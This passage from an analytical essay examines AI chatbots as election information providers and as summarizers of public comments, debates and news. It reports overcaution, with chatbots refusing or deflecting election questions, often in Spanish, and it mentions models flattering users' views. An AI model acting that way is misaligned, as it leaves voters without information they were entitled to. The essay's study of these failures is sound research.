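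The surest way for a chatbot to avoid false statements about elections is to make no claims about them, and sometimes this is also the best service it can offer. When States United asked where the nearest polling place was, ChatGPT mentioned the state's election site in 88.2% of its answers and usually linked to it. An official lookup tool can find the polling place in one step, and the chatbot has no reliable way to find it alone.

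Google went further around February 2, 2026, when its AI began to answer many election questions from private browser windows with only links. The average answer fell from about 225 words to nine, while the average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6. Some links led to state government pages, but the text no longer directed voters to the official site, as more than half of the earlier answers had. States United suggests that money played a part, based on an answer from Google's AI that listed it as one reason when the researchers asked. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence of its maker's motives, and avoiding errors would be enough reason for the change.

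A chatbot that responds with a page of links leaves voters to do the research they may have hoped to avoid. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes voters using AI as a nonpartisan researcher to sort through confusing campaign literature, advertising and commentary. If the chatbot declines to answer, some of them will go back to the advertising. They would also lose an explanation that could have helped. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people who tried a chatbot built to give voting advice mostly agreed that they understood the political landscape better afterwards, though the researchers did not compare this impression with a test of knowledge.

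Chatbots also did worse in Spanish. In the IFPG study, 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish, and sending people to an official page they can't read does little to meet the duty to inform them.

A chatbot can avoid most of these drawbacks by refusing only part of a question. It can explain how the election works, name the races it has confirmed and say which ones it couldn't confirm, with the official link beside each claim. Placement matters, because the Post found that chatbots often put warnings below a long, partly wrong guide. A chatbot can also decline to recommend a candidate and still explain where all of them stand on the issues the voter raised. This doesn't settle how it should describe those issues when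 the dispute is about values.

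## Information provider: answering questions on which people's values differ

Whether 16-year-olds should vote depends on people's values, so a student can't settle the question by checking an official website. The usual advice is that a chatbot should answer such questions neutrally, but Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no AI system can be fully neutral.

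Part of the argument applies to any speaker. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, so it already ranks some views above others. A middle position between left and right is still a political position, and silence tends to favor the stronger side. Nobody could confirm that a speaker had been neutral, because the effects of speech are uncertain and intentions are hidden. The rest is technical. Language models learn from text that people wrote and ratings that people gave, and both carry political leanings. Models also choose their words partly at random, so a model that was neutral on average could still give a particular user a slanted answer.

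Some of these points are stronger than others. A chatbot that sets out the cases for and against a lower voting age doesn't have to hold a middle position itself. Silence may well favor the stronger side in a war, but it is hard to say who gains when a chatbot declines to discuss the voting age. Tolerance and civility do exclude some views, but most people on both sides of most disputes accept those two values. So no answer will be perfectly neutral, but some could come much closer than others. Fisher and colleagues agree, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it.

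| Level | Approximation | What happens when someone asks about the voting age | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The system declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| One answer | Avoidance | It gives a related fact, such as the current voting age | The fact may look like an endorsement |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all the reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
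| One answer | Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as biased | A labeled bias can still influence people |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | It answers everyone in the same way | It can't adapt to the user |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | It leans the way the user leans | It reinforces what the user already thinks |
| One system | System transparency | Its maker publishes its known leanings | The leanings remain |
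| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | The user can choose among systems with different leanings | Users may get contradictory answers |

Not all of these suit an information provider. Reflective neutrality is probably the worst, because a student would hear only their own side and might mistake the answer for a neutral one. Diversity helps only people who consult several systems. Reasonable pluralism fits the role best, but there are many ways to present two sides, and Fisher and colleagues don't say how to choose among them.

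### Equal approval as a definition

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, offer a way to choose. Suppose two groups disagree about an issue, and each rates possible answers to a question on a scale from 0 to 1. Some answers are on the "Pareto frontier", which means that no other answer would raise one group's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier that the two groups approve of most equally:

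$$y^*_x = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}(x)} \left| s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y) \right|$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* is a possible answer, *P(x)* is the set of answers on the frontier, and *s₁* and *s₂* are the two groups' approval scores. The formula picks the answer in *P(x)* with the smallest gap between the scores. The table applies it to four answers about the voting age, using invented scores.

| Answer | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Gap | On the frontier? |
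|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the case for lowering it | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes |
| B: the best arguments on each side | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.02 | Yes |
| C: a few vague remarks | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 | No |
| D: the case against lowering it | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.47 | Yes |

C is perfectly equal, but both groups prefer B to it, so C is not on the frontier and the rule chooses B. Without the frontier condition, a system could count as neutral by giving answers that everyone disliked equally.

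The condition only partly removes this problem. If A scored 0.90 with supporters and 0.63 with opponents, B would still win under the rule, and supporters would lose 0.24 so that opponents could gain 0.01. That isn't obviously fairer. Stray and colleagues allow for other measures of balance, including one based only on the less satisfied group's score, but B would win under that measure too.

Their reason for using approval comes from research on mediation. They argue that neutrality serves to keep the trust of both sides, and that one source everyone trusts is better than several rival sources with their own followers. This definition avoids much of the impossibility argument because it requires no neutral point between left and right. Approval is also easier to measure than intentions. But neutrality then depends on the audience, so an answer about gun control could be neutral in the United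 States and lopsided in Japan.

### Approval across twenty issues

To test the definition, Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue, they took ten questions, ranging from neutral to angry, from Reddit posts. Each of the 200 resulting prompts got eight answers, 1,600 in all. Five were the default answers of leading models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: one for each side, and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. The researchers then recruited 7,434 Americans, who gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

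| Answer | Average approval, conservative side | Average approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The two sides' approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5% on average. People's approval of the balanced answer was less than 10% lower than their approval of an answer that took their own side. By the researchers' definition, the balanced answer was the most neutral of the eight answers on 12 of the 20 issues.

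Liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model except Grok. Conservatives rated GPT's balanced answers almost as highly as liberals did, so general distrust of AI among them can't explain the gap, at least for GPT. Like answer C in the example, Grok's defaults had nearly equal average approval from the two sides, but both preferred the balanced answers. Grok's average also combines opposite leanings, since its answers were more popular with liberals on abortion and with conservatives on deportation.

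A newer test, using a different method, also found a lean to the left. The Washington Post analyzed chatbots' answers on about 29 sensitive issues, according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a report from Taiwan. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly all the issues. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time, both sides 47% of the time, and never only right-leaning arguments.

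Balanced answers lost a lot of approval on some issues, which the averages don't show. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side, and on cutting police funding, liberals' approval was 14% lower. The researchers attribute these drops to people who objected to hearing from the other side at all. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin." People who feel that strongly may well switch to a chatbot that agrees with them, and these are the issues where a shared source would be most useful.

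Another result shows that asking users whether an answer was fair isn't enough. When people rated the statement "This AI response is fair", balanced answers scored at most 2% lower than answers that took the rater's own side. So people saw a one-sided answer in their favor as at least as fair as a balanced one. A company that relied on users' ratings without asking which side each user was on could easily end up with a model that flatters everyone.

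Stray and colleagues claim only that the public needs some widely trusted AI systems that are neutral. They don't want every AI to pass their test, and they see good arguments for systems built for advocacy. The campaign's speech on the voting age would fail the test badly, but an open advocate doesn't need to pass it.

### Where equal treatment misleads

People may approve of inaccurate answers or reject accurate ones. Stray and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by choosing issues on which people's values differ, such as whether to tax carbon, and leaving out purely factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing.

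Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether raw milk is as safe to drink as pasteurized milk. It isn't, because pasteurization kills bacteria that can make people seriously ill. An accurate answer might score 0.85 with people who avoid raw milk and 0.35 with people who drink it. An answer that gave "it's safe" and "it's dangerous" a paragraph each might score 0.62 and 0.60. Both answers are on the frontier, so the rule would choose the second. That answer would mislead people through false balance, which means treating two claims as equally credible when the evidence clearly favors one.

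Whether shops should be allowed to sell raw milk depends partly on how much freedom people should have to take risks with their own health. A good answer could give each side a paragraph, as long as both paragraphs got the facts about the bacteria right. Many questions involve both facts and values. An answer about lowering the voting age should give both sides' arguments, but it shouldn't balance "Austria lowered it in 2007" with "no country has ever tried it", even if many opponents believe the second claim.

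Stray and colleagues expect their rule to favor accuracy anyway, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side, but they call this an open empirical question. The British experiments on persuasion give reason to doubt it, because participants barely noticed when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. People may be better at spotting errors made by their opponents than by a polite stranger in a chat, but they would still need to know the facts.

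The researchers also suspect that most factual disputes are really about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. That may be true of disputes over the effects of a minimum wage, but not of those over a registration deadline. If a chatbot gives the wrong date, its answer is wrong even if both parties' voters like it.

A simple repair would be to discard inaccurate answers first and apply equal approval to the rest. Somebody would then have to judge accuracy, a task the approval method largely avoids, but an information provider has to make that judgment anyway. Climate Assembly UK made such a judgment when it let its informants tell members where the balance of opinion lay.

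False balance can also occur on questions of value. A chatbot that offers two perspectives on slavery, for example, suggests that the matter is open. Fisher and colleagues asked several older models 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which bans slavery among other things, and thought a model should answer them directly. GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%. The exact figures are uncertain because an AI model sorted the answers and agreed with human checkers only about 75% of the time.

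An information provider needs a way to decide which positions count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest counting how many people hold each one. If an answer has room for five positions, it would include the view of any group that makes up a fifth of the population and broadly agrees on the issue. Nobody has to judge which ideas are reasonable, and defenders of slavery would be left out because there are too few of them. But the rule would include a falsehood that a fifth of the population believes, so it needs a check for accuracy.

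Once a group qualifies, its approval counts as much as that of a far larger group. Some critics argue that treating unequal groups equally preserves the existing order. Stray and colleagues reply that the weaker side is often smaller and so gains from this rule, and that people disagree about which side is weaker.

### One-sided summaries above a balanced page

Balance would matter less if people corrected for a slanted answer by reading other sources. Xu, Dash and colleagues tested something close to this in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), with 2,004 American adults. Each participant saw a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had twelve results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Some pages also had a 100-word AI summary, at the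 top or in the middle, that covered only the benefits or only the harms.

People who read a summary of benefits rated the product or practice 0.38 points more favorably on a six-point scale than people who saw no summary, and those who read about harms rated it 0.40 points less favorably. Each shift is about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with about 13 for the AI persuaders in the British experiments. The comparison is rough, since people may hold weaker views about sweeteners than about politics. Summaries of harms also changed people's intentions and their support for related policies by about a third of a point, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either.

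The summaries added no information to the page, so the change came from selecting and repeating what was already there. The opposing results were visible but did not cancel the effect. Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the topic, who are also the people most likely to need an information provider.

The researchers made the summaries one-sided on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that real search summaries are slanted. Participants couldn't click on the results, and they gave their opinions immediately afterwards, so the effect may have faded later. The experiment also didn't test a balanced summary, which might have left attitudes unchanged or moved them toward the side with the more vivid arguments. Changing people's attitudes isn't always a fault, because an accurate summary about raw milk should make some readers more cautious. In this experiment,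 though, the researchers randomly assigned readers to see either the benefits or the harms.

### Neutrality rules from the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer requests for "factual information or analysis" truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

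The order mainly treats an AI system as an information provider, since it is about answers to people who want facts. Its exception for judgments the user requests allows advocacy, so an official could still ask for a one-sided speech.

The order's wording is less neutral. It gives only one example of an ideological dogma, "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), and it lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts it objects to. Stray and colleagues treat DEI as one of their 20 contested issues and give equal weight to approval from each side. But some of the order's complaints are about accuracy, such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers. Such errors would count as failures under any of the definitions here.

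In the constitution it wrote for its model, Claude, Anthropic says that by default it wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy, and to be right to do so. The equal-approval rule lacks the second condition, so it would count misplaced trust too. Claude should keep its political opinions to itself unless someone asks, as most professionals who deal with the public do. It should be accurate on sensitive topics and present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". Under this standard, Claude would answer questions about raw milk and slavery directly and give a balanced answer on the voting age, though someone still has to judge where a consensus exists.

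This, too, describes an information provider, and one of the character traits in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) includes the sentence "I believe my role is to inform". But the company's main test of even-handedness mostly measures whether a model helps both sides equally well. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that approach a topic from opposite sides, many of them requests for a persuasive essay or an argument, and an AI grader compares the responses. A model that wrote excellent propaganda for both parties would score well. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95%, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). This is consistent with the Post's finding about the next version, because a model can help both sides equally on request and still lean one way when someone asks an open question.

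OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. One of the Model Spec's principles, "Seek the truth together", is that models should help users make their own decisions and not steer them with an agenda. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* adds that models also must not steer people by leaving out important perspectives. An answer about climate policy, for example, should cover both economic and environmental arguments.

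By default, the AI again acts as an information provider, but the user can change this. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Assume an objective point of view" as a user-level rule, so a user can override it by asking for one side. It is riskier when the business that runs a chatbot changes the default, because its customers may not know about the change, while a user who asks for one side does. OpenAI forbids developers to pretend a model is neutral while secretly pushing an agenda, and the White House order has a similar condition. Anthropic also lets such businesses change Claude's political defaults, within limits, and bans deceptive political campaigns.

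All three standards fit a summarizer less well. Anthropic's preference for neutral terms over loaded ones, for example, could lead Claude to soften a news article it was supposed to summarize.

Each company also tests its own models by its own standard. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that OpenAI found GPT-5 less biased than any of its earlier models, while Anthropic's test scored GPT-5 at 89%, below both Claude models. OpenAI's test looks for personal opinions, one-sided coverage and amplified political emotion, but the company never defines "bias", according to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition.

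This matters more now that the US government is turning its principles into contract terms. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that language models give probabilistic answers and can't guarantee perfect accuracy. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, then softened its contract clause. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the clause now calls for "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factually and no longer bans partisan or ideological judgments. The Pentagon still treats the order's principles as mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

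Federal oversight may extend beyond the AI systems the government buys. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that answer questions, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). Critics, including Techdirt in *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026), object that the agency would be judging political content in the name of consumer protection. The 2025 order itself said the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market.

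The softened purchasing clause still lets the government test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend their use at any time. The results will depend on the test. If the standard were equal approval, GPT's balanced answers would pass but its default ones would need to change. A test for DEI alone could pass a model that leaned the other way.

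## Summarizer: public comments, parliamentary debates and partisan articles

Giving each side one paragraph can badly misreport what a particular group of people said, even though it can be a fair way to explain a dispute over values. Suppose an AI system has 200 words to tell the council what 100 residents said about a plan to close Main Street to cars on Saturdays. Eighty support the closure, 15 oppose it, and 5 would support it if the buses could still run. The supporters have two arguments, safety for children and more pleasant shopping, and 40 people make each. The opponents have five, about deliveries, disabled parking, traffic on side streets, lost trade and the cost of staffing the barriers, and three people make each.

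| Rule for dividing the space | For (80 comments) | Against (15) | Conditional (5) | What a hasty reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the comments | 160 words | 30 words | 10 words | The opponents had little to say |
| Equally | 67 words | 67 words | 67 words | Residents are split three ways |
| Each distinct argument once | 50 words | 125 words | 25 words | Most residents object |

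Every sentence in all three summaries could be true. Under the proportional rule, the summary would use 160 words for the supporters and repeat two arguments several times. It would have 30 words for the opponents, enough to list five objections but explain only one. It would have just enough room to say of the conditional group, "Five would support it if the buses could still run."

*Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) calls the first rule ratio fairness and the second equal fairness. It mostly uses ratio fairness, on the grounds that a summary should follow the distribution of its source. *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) traces equal representation to the moral idea that people deserve redress for undeserved inequalities, such as those of birth. That idea could justify giving two ethnic groups equal space, but it is a weaker reason to do the same for two opinions,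 since nobody has wronged the five residents by not agreeing with them.

*Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) uses a looser version of proportion, borrowed from a US agency's test for bias in hiring. Under this test, no group's rate of inclusion may fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. If the supporters got two words per comment, the opponents would need at least 1.6 per comment, or 24 in all. Equal space fails this test by a wide margin, because it gives the supporters 0.8 words per comment and the conditional group 13.

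### When many people make the same point

Proportion works badly when the comments repeat each other. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, give an example in which 67% of reviews are positive and mostly discuss the same two topics, while the other 33% are negative and cover four. A proportional summary has to repeat a positive topic to fill its quota. Their alternative, Equal Coverage, takes a random comment and a random sentence of the summary and asks how likely the sentence is to cover the comment. That likelihood should be the same for every group:

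$$EC = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\,p - p_k\,\right|$$

Here *K* is the number of groups, *pₖ* is the likelihood for comments from group *k*, and *p* is the likelihood for all comments together. A score of zero is perfectly fair. The last row of the table scores zero if each argument takes one sentence, because residents on every side then find their argument in exactly one of the eight sentences.

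The space given to each view then no longer shows how many people hold it, so the summary has to say so in words. Li, Zhang and colleagues point out that language models can write "most" or "a few", and exact numbers are better still. A summary for the council could open with the count and spend the rest of its space on the eight arguments. This would probably serve the councilors best. However, an opening count may not fully offset a long list of objections, just as opposing search results on the same page did not offset a one-sided summary.

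People can also exploit each rule. A campaign can gain space under the proportional rule by sending copies of one letter, under the coverage rule by splitting one complaint into ten, and under the equal-space rule by getting itself counted as a separate group. Someone therefore has to decide whether "deliveries" and "lost trade" are one argument or two, and readers of the summary rarely see that decision.

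The best rule also depends on what readers will do with the summary. A council that wants to know how popular the closure is needs the count most. But a US federal agency drafting a regulation is also looking for problems it has missed, so one comment that spots a drafting error may be more useful to it than a thousand form letters. In *DOCKET* (2026), a dataset of 42.3 million comments on proposed federal rules, commenters discuss specific provisions and bring specialized knowledge about a third of the time. When agencies rewrite a provision, they adopt commenters' wording in 11% to 26% of cases.

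In the same project, language models wrote their own comments. They mostly made the same claims as government and industry commenters, and rarely those of labor unions, advocates or individuals, even when the prompt gave them a persona. This is a practical reason for the rule that a summarizer should add no arguments, since its additions would probably reflect the views of only some of the interested groups.

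A summary can also lose people's views when the comments are sorted, before the summary is written. One sorting prompt in *When Models Disagree* (2026) allows only "support" or "oppose". The five residents who care about the buses would have to be put in one of these groups, so the council would see 85 to 15 or 80 to 20. The prompt also calls for a sentence or two on each comment's main point, so the buses might be mentioned there, but they wouldn't show up in the totals.

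### Minority opinions in DeliberationBank

DeliberationBank is a dataset for testing how well AI summaries represent the people whose opinions they condense. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), in its version of March 2026, researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. Half the questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and half were open, such as how to improve tipping. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Then 4,500 other people each wrote down their own view, read a summary and gave it four scores from 1 to 5:

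- Representativeness: how far the summary reflects the rater's own perspective.
- Informativeness: how much useful information it provides.
- Neutrality: whether it gives a balanced and unbiased view of the issue.
- Policy approval: whether the rater would approve of policymakers using it to make decisions.

To score many more summaries, the researchers trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict these ratings. It takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and produces four scores between 0 and 1. Its scores correlated with people's at about 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The best general-purpose model they tried without extra examples reached about 0.20. Some of the disagreement may come from inconsistency in the human ratings, since only one person rated each item. But on two questions outside its training, the judge's correlations fell to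 between 0.05 and 0.23, so it would be unreliable for a consultation on a new subject.

The judge's scores differed only slightly among 18 models. GPT-5 mini came first with an average of 0.62 across the four scores, and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B came last with 0.55. Summaries improved as the models got more opinions, up to about 100, and then leveled off.

To study minority opinions more closely, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They asked each person whether their opinion differed from most people's in the country. On tariffs, the summaries' representativeness was up to 0.08 lower for people who said yes than for everyone else. That is about two thirds of a point on the original five-point scale, and about as large as the difference between the best and worst models'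 overall scores. On the open question about AI, the gap was about 0.02.

The researchers also used software to identify minority opinions without asking anyone. The software converted each opinion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picked out the 10% least like others on the same side or topic. These opinions scored about 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. In random groups of the same size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size can't explain the result.

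Of everyone who felt in the minority or made a rare argument, only about 9% did both. One person who felt in the minority wrote that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and "more data is needed", which many others had also said. Another person made the rare argument that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race and ethnicity, but did not feel unusual. A council that relied only on people saying they feel unheard, or only on software that looks for rare arguments, would miss most of the other group.

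It is less clear that these gaps are unfair. One of the unusual opinions came from a person who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, and a good summary of 1,000 opinions would probably leave that out. Even a perfectly proportional summary would reflect rare views less fully than common ones. The random groups show that minority opinions get lower scores, but we would need a separate standard for what each opinion deserves to show that they get less than their due share. The tariff result is more worrying than the kombucha example because, when a question has two sides, leaving out the minority may mean leaving out one side entirely.

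The ratings behind the judge have a related weakness. The raters had written none of the opinions being summarized, so a rater could give an accurate summary a low score because nobody in the source shared the rater's view. A better test would ask the people whose opinions were summarized whether the summary conveys what they said. A council could run the same test before it votes.

The study's introduction lists order bias among its findings, but the results don't support this. In lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions, an opinion's position had little effect on how well two models represented it.

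### Speakers in the middle of a debate

Position mattered more in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025), which had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches. Unlike a list of comments, a debate requires readers to know who said what, and the usual automatic measures are bad at checking that. The paper shows this with an invented debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls it a waste of money and Ringo prefers pastries. One common measure gives 0.72 to a summary that swaps John's and Paul's opinions and 0.71 to one that omits Ringo, but only 0.62 to an accurate paraphrase.

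The paper's own method scores each speaker separately. Another language model reads only the summary and reconstructs what a given speaker said, and software compares the reconstruction with the original speech. If the summary leaves a speaker out, there is nothing to reconstruct and that speaker's score is zero. Three experts checked a sample of the reconstructions and judged 96% of them accurate.

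By this measure, the summaries represented some speakers worse than others:

- **Speaking order.** People who spoke in the middle of a debate tended to do worst. The two Claude models favored early speakers, while the small models Gemma 3 and Phi-4 favored late ones and left out many in the middle altogether. GPT-5 showed the least effect.
- **Language.** In the larger models, speeches in languages other than English came through less faithfully. This happened even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, which may themselves have lost something.
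- **Party.** Left-of-center parties did better in the Claude summaries, and also in Phi-4's once the researchers had reduced the effect of speaking order.

The party gap arose mainly because the summaries left out more of what right-of-center speakers had said. Falsely attributed claims were not noticeably more common for those speakers. An omission is harder for a reader to notice than a misquotation, which the speaker can point out. The comparison adjusted for speaking order but not for how long or how concrete the speeches were, so a political lean in the models is only one possible cause.

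Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not reduce the effect of speaking order. Summarizing in stages worked better. A model first summarized each speech separately under fixed headings, such as issue, position, arguments and proposals. It then combined the speeches' entries under each heading and wrote the final summary from these. At the first step, therefore, no speech was lost in the middle of a long text.

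Some of the improvement came from lowering the scores of opening speakers. The study's statistical model for Claude Sonnet 4 implies that staging raised the score of someone in the middle of a debate from about 0.18 to 0.26 and lowered the first speaker's from about 0.46 to 0.38. That seems fair, since speaking first is no reason to get more attention. Staging did not remove the language or party gaps. In Phi-4, the party gap appeared only with staging, because the ordinary summaries had left out too many speakers for a difference between parties to show.

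The lack of an order effect in DeliberationBank doesn't contradict this. Its comments were much shorter than speeches, its summaries didn't have to name anyone, and one of the two models it tested was GPT-5 mini, which is closely related to the model that did best on the debates.

### Merging opinions before writing about them

With staging, a language model still combines conflicting views as it writes. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula for that step instead, and tests the method on film reviews. A model turns each review into a short list of opinions, such as "plot: positive" and "pacing: negative", covering up to seven aspects of the film. The formula then measures how far every possible overall verdict departs from the individual reviews and selects the one with the smallest total disagreement.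 If several verdicts tie, it averages them. A language model then puts the result into words.

Merging the reviewers' opinions before writing the summary helped weak models most. An AI grader scored summaries from 1 to 10 on how well they preserved disagreements between reviewers. The small model LLaMA-3B scored 1.2 when it had to combine the reviews as it wrote and 6.4 when the opinions were merged beforehand. Qwen3-4B scored about 6.7 either way. So the method makes results more consistent across models, which would help a council that can't afford the best one, but it doesn't make good models much better.

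Using the formula for public comments can leave out the minority's view. Aghaebe and colleagues present merging as an alternative to majority voting, but if the total is a simple sum, the two often give the same answer. On Main Street, a verdict of "support" would conflict with the views of 15 opponents and "oppose" with those of 80 supporters, so the formula would produce "support" and omit the opposition. For a consultation, the merged list would have to keep the number of people on each side, and preferably their arguments too.

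It is useful to separate deciding how to weigh opinions from writing the summary. People can read and object to a formula or an explicit rule, such as the Irish drugs assembly's three-table threshold for themes. If a model weighs opinions while composing a paragraph, there is no rule to inspect.

### Partisan articles in milder words

A summary can include everyone's views and still misreport how they feel. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, July 2026) tested the summary buttons in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet on 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets, collecting 41,331 summaries. On average, the article supported 83% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. Most of the rest were loosely worded or added background not in the article, and the researchers estimated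 that fewer than 1% of all sentences were entirely made up.

The summaries were also milder than the articles. About 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones got a less slanted summary, and 56% of angry articles got a less angry one. Neutral articles stayed politically neutral about 95% of the time. The softening was uneven, however:

| What the article conveyed | Share of summaries that were more neutral |
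|---|---|
| Approval of Republicans | 41% |
| Approval of Democrats | 35% |
| Criticism of Democrats | 33% |
| Criticism of Republicans | 23% |

Both differences are unfavorable to Republicans, because the browsers toned down praise of them more often and criticism of them less often. The difference in criticism appeared in all three browsers, but the difference in praise was clear only in Edge (53% to 37%).

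The articles may be part of the reason. Xia and colleagues read a sample of 20 and found that anti-Republican articles tended to focus on their criticism throughout, while criticism of Democrats was more often a side theme in an article praising Republicans, and so easier to drop. But they also found signs that Edge treats the parties differently. Edge usually introduces its text as a "clear, concise summary", and sometimes as a "neutral" one instead, which it did for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. Comet reported that an article argues it is misleading to blame Trump for something, while Edge wrote that the article "discusses whether" he is responsible.

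An AI model judged the slant of both articles and summaries. It agreed with a human reader about 80% of the time on ideology and somewhat more often on the parties. Some of the softening may also come from shortening, because a short text has less room for loaded words. Neither the model's errors nor the shortening would easily explain why one browser softened right-leaning articles much more than left-leaning ones when the other two did not.

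### Neutral about a view and faithful to it

A reader who clicks the button above an angry report on a tax bill may only want to know what the bill does. The browser is then acting as an information provider with one article as its source, and milder wording does little harm. Someone who clicks it above an opinion column probably wants to know what the columnist thinks, so a milder summary would give them the wrong answer. Xia and colleagues note that a journalist's tone can convey how urgent or important an event is, and can make the journalist's own bias easier to see.

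A summary that keeps a partisan article's claims but drops its heated tone could make them more persuasive. People who saw ChatGPT as politically biased were harder to persuade, and a heated tone may put readers on their guard in the same way. Xia and colleagues did not measure effects on readers, so this is a guess.

In a public consultation, the loss is easier to see. Suppose one of the 15 opponents on Main Street writes, "The council has lied to this street for ten years, and this will finish us off." A summarizer could report it in either of these ways:

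> One resident raised concerns about communication and the effect on local trade.

> One resident accuses the council of lying to the street for ten years and says the closure will finish it off.

The second version is as neutral as the first because it does not endorse the accusation, and the councilors also learn how angry the resident is. A summarizer can use a verb such as "accuses" to report a view faithfully while staying neutral in its own voice. The two aims can still conflict. A council may not want to publish a slur, for example, but the summary can say that the writer used abusive language.

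Tests of summaries often combine the two duties. DeliberationBank's overall score averages representativeness with neutrality, so a model can make up for leaving out a view by sounding balanced. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) measures them separately, testing 13 open models on sets of news articles from left, center and right. One measure counts the sentences with a neutral tone. Another checks whether the summary is as favorable or hostile to the people and organizations in the news as the articles were. If the articles are hostile to a politician, a bland summary does well on the first measure and badly on the second. Instructions to be fair considerably changed the scores for neutral tone but hardly changed those for matching the articles, so they may affect how neutral a summary sounds without making it more faithful.

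They also found that models that did well on equal space tended to do worse on proportional space, and vice versa, as the Main Street example would suggest.

Summaries can also fail in the opposite direction, by adding fear. In the browser study, 12% of articles that expressed no fear got a summary that did, often because the summary kept a threat and dropped the qualifications around it. One article said first that a fire was under control and then where it had started. The summaries gave the same facts but began with the fire breaking out, so readers learned of the danger before the reassurance.

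### A pull toward the center

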